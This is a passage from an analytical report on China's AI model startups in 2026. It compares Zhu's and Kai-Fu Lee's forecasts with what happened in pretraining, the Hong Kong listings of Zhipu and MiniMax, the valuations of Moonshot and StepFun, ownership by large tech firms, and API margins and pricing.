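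Baichuan has probably stopped frontier pretraining. In 张's account, it plunged into medicine while Moonshot and StepFun kept to foundation models, but this is a journalist's summary, and no statement from Wang supports it. With a family-doctor product on the market, Baichuan also looks like an application company that makes its own model, though revenue from the product would be better evidence than its launch. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a larger company has absorbed Baichuan.

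### Lee's own forecasts

Many others shared Zhu's expectation that most of these companies would drop out. In an interview with The Information in late 2023, Lee predicted a shakeout among China's AI startups. He said they were in a "qualifying round" to prove that they could build a good model, after which the survivors would have to show revenue and eventually profit. In Hong Kong in March 2024, he forecast the next stage, a "reckoning." "That science fair phase needs to end," he said, as quoted by Hetzner (2024) in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*. Investors would soon ask each company for its revenue, growth and break-even date.

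At the time, Kai-Fu Lee was talking about other companies. He told the same audience that 01.AI's sparing use of chips had cut its lag behind the American leaders from eight years to less than one. Within about three months he had cancelled 01.AI's largest model, and by January 2025 the company had become the first of the six tigers to say publicly that it was leaving the largest models to a big company.

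His later forecasts were more specific. In January 2025 he saw no chance that China's model startups would be wiped out, but he expected that in three years nobody would call any company a "large-model company", just as nobody calls ByteDance a mobile internet company. This sounds like Zhu's five-year forecast but is much weaker, because a company could become known for its products while staying independent and training its own models. In March 2025 he predicted that the Chinese field would narrow to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 sixteen months later already counts against that prediction.

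### Are Lee's causes the ones Zhu named?

Lee's concerns partly matched Zhu's, and both men wanted to see paying customers early. According to Jiemian, Zhu based his five-year forecast on the lack of a business model, because prices had fallen below cost and startups could not keep up. Lee complained that the big companies controlled consumers and their traffic, and that most projects for Chinese businesses lost money.

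Zhu and Lee disagree about the cost of models, though. Zhu later estimated that a Chinese follower could catch up with a new American model for $5 million to $10 million. If that had been true for 01.AI in 2024, it could have paid for an attempt out of one year's revenue. Lee gave up on competing at the frontier because he thought it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with chips hard to get. Zhu's figure is for imitating one model and Lee's is for leasing a large cluster for a year, but Lee's explains why 01.AI gave up. Zhu's argument about cheap followers better fits what 01.AI did next. Once DeepSeek was giving away a strong model, 01.AI had little reason to keep paying for its own smaller ones, and it adopted DeepSeek in the same month that Zhu was urging startups to do so.

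Zhu's objections still apply to Lee's move into business software. Zhu doubts that a startup can sell office agents in competition with the owners of China's workplace messaging services. Lee is betting that he can avoid that competition by selling directly to chief executives and by working abroad, where 01.AI earns about half its revenue. He told 虎嗅网 that he had met more than a hundred chief executives in a year and closed a deal with 10% to 15% of them. Lee, who is 65 and well known, can get a small company these meetings, but this approach also makes 01.AI's sales depend heavily on him.

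## The four that kept training, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun

Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun kept making their own models while 01.AI and Baichuan changed strategy. In 2025 Zhipu released GLM-4.5, Moonshot released Kimi K2, MiniMax released M1 and M2, and StepFun released Step 3. All four released newer models in 2026. A new version number doesn't prove new pretraining, though, because a company can also improve an existing model.

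### What they trained in 2026

Moonshot is the clearest case. On 17 July 2026, it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) summarises the technical report, in which Moonshot's team admitted that quick gains from letting models compute for longer before answering had hidden how little the company was investing in larger pretraining runs. The team named this as an important reason why Moonshot had fallen further behind the leaders. So Moonshot put more into pretraining after Zhu had advised startups to stop.

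MiniMax released M4 on 3 December 2026. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for each token. Three days later, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said that pretraining had largely finished almost two months before the release, according to Yicai's *MiniMax创始人复盘过去一年* (刘, 2026). The company then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That stage used 20% as much computing power as pretraining, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026).

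Yan was open about the failure of the previous model, M3. Only one department was working on language models at the time, and he spent the next five months reorganising the company around them.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and later GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture and number of parameters. Zhipu improved the model through more reinforcement learning, so GLM-5.3 is not evidence of a new pretraining run. But the company also released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, which it pretrained on roughly 30 trillion tokens of text and other media. On 31 August it announced that it was training its next base model, according to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*.

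StepFun released Step 3.7 Flash at the end of May 2026, after several speech and image models, one of which has only 3.5 billion parameters. The company focuses on models for phones and cars, where speed and low cost matter more than size. It clearly still trains models, but there is less evidence that it pretrains at a scale close to that of Kimi K3 or M4.

In a public ranking from July 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, placed Kimi K3 third overall and GLM-5.2 in the top ten. 虎嗅网 reported that month that Kimi K3 ranked first and GLM-5.2 fourth on Frontend Code Arena, where users vote on models' web-design code. The scores published with M4 come from MiniMax itself. Yan gave the model 50 points and called it a small starting point.

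### The exits Zhu did not foresee

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.2 a share, and MiniMax followed the next day at HK$165.

Zhipu's shares reached HK$2,980 during trading on 22 June, more than 25 times the issue price. They fell 28% on 17 July and another 20% on the next trading day, then rose 37% the day after. On 31 August they closed at HK$1,195, which valued the company at HK$556 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). The shares lost more than 10% on 15 October and were up 20% at one point on 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026).

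MiniMax did much worse. Its shares peaked at HK$1,330 early in the year and had fallen to HK$297.2 by 6 August. They ended the week of M4's release at HK$155.4, 88% below the peak and 6% below the issue price, even after rising nearly 40% in two trading days. Just before the release, they must have been about a third below the issue price.

These prices give a rough idea of investors' returns. Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before a listing and agree not to sell for a fixed period, paid nearly HK$3 billion for about 25.7 million Zhipu shares at the issue price. On 31 August those shares were worth about HK$30.7 billion, a paper gain of nearly HK$28 billion if nobody had sold. An investor who bought MiniMax shares at its listing would have gained 80% by selling on 6 August, but had a paper loss of 6% if still holding them on 4 December 2026. Venture funds that invested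 before the listings paid different prices, so their returns differed.

Most holders could not have sold at the top in June, because the restrictions on the first large holders did not end until July. For the first six months only 2.67% of Zhipu's shares traded freely, so modest buying could move the price a lot. In July, Zhipu and MiniMax shares worth $11.5 billion became available for sale, according to *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026). Nearly 70% of Zhipu's cornerstone investors had said they would hold for the long term, and its shares rose on the day those investors became free to sell. Holders whose restrictions had ended could still have sold at a large profit in July and August.

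By 30 June, Zhipu had spent more than 93% of the money it raised in its listing. In July it sold new shares at HK$1,588 each, raising about HK$31.4 billion (some 27 billion yuan). That would cover nearly seven years of adjusted losses at the early 2026 rate, but the money will probably run out much sooner because Zhipu is also paying for a one-gigawatt data centre. By the end of August, the shares were trading a quarter below the July sale price.

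Moonshot and StepFun have raised their money privately. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4.3 billion to $20 billion in May 2026, more than $30 billion in July and about $50 billion by September. A stake bought at $4.3 billion rose less than the company's valuation, which grew almost twelvefold, because Moonshot issued new shares and its valuation includes the roughly $7.5 billion it raised in 2026.

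In early September, Chinese media reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. It hopes to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026) gives the planned date as the first quarter of 2027.

StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January and almost $2.5 billion in a pre-listing round in May. In June it was about to apply for its own Hong Kong listing, and leading investors were proposing a valuation of up to $12 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). Investors in both companies have large paper gains but have not yet had a public market to sell in.

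### Who owns a share of them

As of early December 2026 there was no public sign that any of the four had agreed to a merger or a takeover. The large technology companies are nevertheless among their owners:

- Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Zhipu and in MiniMax.
- Alibaba and Tencent also back Moonshot, and Meituan joined its funding round of more than $2 billion in May 2026, along with the state-owned operator China Mobile.
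- Tencent took part in StepFun's funding rounds of December 2024 and January 2026, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026).

These reports name the investors but don't give their percentage stakes. Those stakes, along with voting rights, would show how much influence each investor has. Moonshot will have to disclose its main shareholders when it publishes a prospectus.

A minority stake is different from the sale Zhu recommended, in which one large company takes control and the earlier investors get their money back. When Tencent buys new shares in a funding round, the money goes to the startup, the founders stay in charge and the earlier investors are still waiting for an exit. Alibaba and Tencent are also competitors, so a company with both as shareholders is harder for either to take over.

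Such a company may still depend on Alibaba and Tencent, which sell rival models and rent out the computing power that model startups need. MiniMax still uses public cloud services, although Yan said it had rebuilt 80% of its infrastructure over the past year. It has adapted M4 to run on both Alibaba's and Huawei's chips. A supplier that is also a competitor and a shareholder could raise its prices or serve its own models first when chips are short. It could also hire away the startup's researchers, as Alibaba did at 01.AI, and leave the company independent in name only.

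StepFun depends on a different group, phone makers. Its models run on more than 42 million phones and cars, by its own count, and it works with OPPO, Honor and ZTE, according to a June 2026 column on DoNews. ZTE is also an investor, as is Huaqin, which builds phones for other brands. These companies are unlikely to buy StepFun for its researchers, but if one of them left, StepFun could lose both a customer and an investor.

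In September, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi in return for a share of the revenue, which would make it less dependent on Chinese cloud companies. The Chinese state also has some influence over Moonshot, since new rules required it to dismantle its offshore holding company before it could list, as The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports. Neither amounts to ownership by a larger technology company, which was the subject of Zhu's forecast.

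### Can revenue pay for the research?

Zhipu is the best test of Zhu's economic argument. In 2025 it had revenue of 724 million yuan at a gross margin of 41%, and it spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development, according to 凌霄. Its gross profit of about 297 million yuan covered about 9% of that spending. MiniMax had a gross margin of 25.4%, and its gross profit covered about 8% of its research spending. At that margin, it would have needed about $1 billion of revenue to pay for all of its research.

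Zhipu's business then shifted quickly from installations to its API. In the first half of 2026 its revenue reached 954 million yuan, five times that of a year earlier, and 86.5% of it came from the API. Its overall margin fell to 26.4% because API sales have lower margins than installations, which had been its main source of revenue in 2025. Research spending rose by a third to 2.13 billion yuan in six months, an annual rate of about 4.26 billion. Gross profit covered about 12% of the half-year's research spending.

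The table gives the yearly revenue that Zhipu would need to pay for its research, ignoring marketing and administration.

| Gross margin | Revenue needed for 2025 research | Revenue needed at the early 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 41% (Zhipu in 2025) | 7.8 billion yuan | 10.4 billion yuan |
| 24.6% (its API business in early 2026) | 12.9 billion yuan | 17.3 billion yuan |
| 15% (the middle of Zhu's range) | 21.2 billion yuan | 28.4 billion yuan |

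Zhipu reported annual recurring revenue (ARR) of about $1 billion (6.8 billion yuan) in early July 2026, and its ARR reached $1.6 billion (about 10.8 billion yuan) by the end of August. At its 2025 margin, Zhipu would earn just enough on that revenue to cover its research spending. It would cover about 62% of that spending at its actual API margin, and only 38% at Zhu's 15% margin.

ARR is also a generous measure because Zhipu multiplied its August revenue by twelve, which assumes that customers who pay by use will keep using just as much. The growth is real, since August alone brought in about 900 million yuan, nearly as much as the whole first half, but one month is a short record. Research costs will probably rise too. In a July letter to staff, Tang Jie announced a plan called "Touch High" and wrote that Zhipu would aim for the next stage of AGI rather than short-term income from applications.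 In the first half of the year, the increase in gross profit was less than 30% of the increase in research spending.

Fewer figures are available for Moonshot and StepFun. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Moonshot's ARR was $300 million in June 2026, before Kimi K3 came out. StepFun had revenue of almost 500 million yuan in 2025 and expected about 1.2 billion in 2026. Its highest proposed valuation, $12 billion, was roughly 160 times its 2025 revenue. Investors who buy at such prices are paying for future growth, so Zhu's doubts about the business matter more for them than for early investors.

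### Higher prices and the price war

Zhipu's API usage grew in 2026 even as it raised prices, contrary to Zhu's warning about losing API customers overnight to a cheaper rival. It raised API prices by a total of about 83% in the first quarter, and usage grew by about 400% from a year earlier. By the end of August its average price had roughly doubled since January, and customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens. Its API margin rose to 24.6%, from slightly below zero a year earlier. That is not far above Zhu's range, but he expected margins to fall to that level, and Zhipu's rose.

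Zhipu's ARR grew by 60% between early July and the end of August, even though Moonshot released the higher-ranked Kimi K3 in the middle of July. This is only a partial test of Zhu's claim, because Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than four times the $3.52 that Zhipu charged for GLM-5.2.

Zhu attributes the price rises to scarce computing power. A company that cannot meet demand has no reason to cut its prices, even if its product is no better than a competitor's. There is good evidence of a shortage. Zhipu could not meet demand for its programming subscription after raising the price by 83%, and Kimi K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity. In December, 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) described market worries about a lack of computing power for Chinese models.

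But a general shortage alone cannot explain why Moonshot could charge four times as much as Zhipu in the same month. Customers seem to have paid extra for a better model. Some of the difference may also reflect cost, since very large models usually cost more to run.

M4 offers a cleaner comparison because it is almost the same size as Kimi K3. MiniMax charges foreign customers $3.10 per million output tokens, about a fifth of K3's launch price, and it also appears to have lower costs. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 on a Huawei chip produced about three times as many tokens as Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 on a much more powerful Nvidia chip, according to 中国基金报's *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (2026). If independent tests find the two models equally good and Moonshot's customers leave within weeks, Zhu's account of the API business will look right. If Moonshot keeps them without a large price cut, Yang Zhilin's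 claim that tokens from different models are not interchangeable will look stronger.

New computing capacity will provide another test of whether scarcity or quality caused the price rises. If scarcity was the cause, weak and strong models should have become more expensive together during the shortage, and prices should fall towards cost as Huawei and Alibaba supply more chips and Zhipu's data centre opens. If quality was the cause, the best models should keep a premium over others that cost as much to run, even when there is plenty of capacity. Zhipu itself already sells a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at about a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2.

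Zhipu's next accounts should also help. The company reported that its cost of producing a token had fallen by about 80% since January while the average price doubled. Those changes would take a service from breaking even to a gross margin of about 90%, far above the 24.6% Zhipu reported for the half-year. Perhaps most of the improvement came late in the period, or Zhipu was selling well below cost in January, or its cost figure leaves out much of what it pays for computing. If the improvement came late, the API margin for the second half of 2026 should be much higher.
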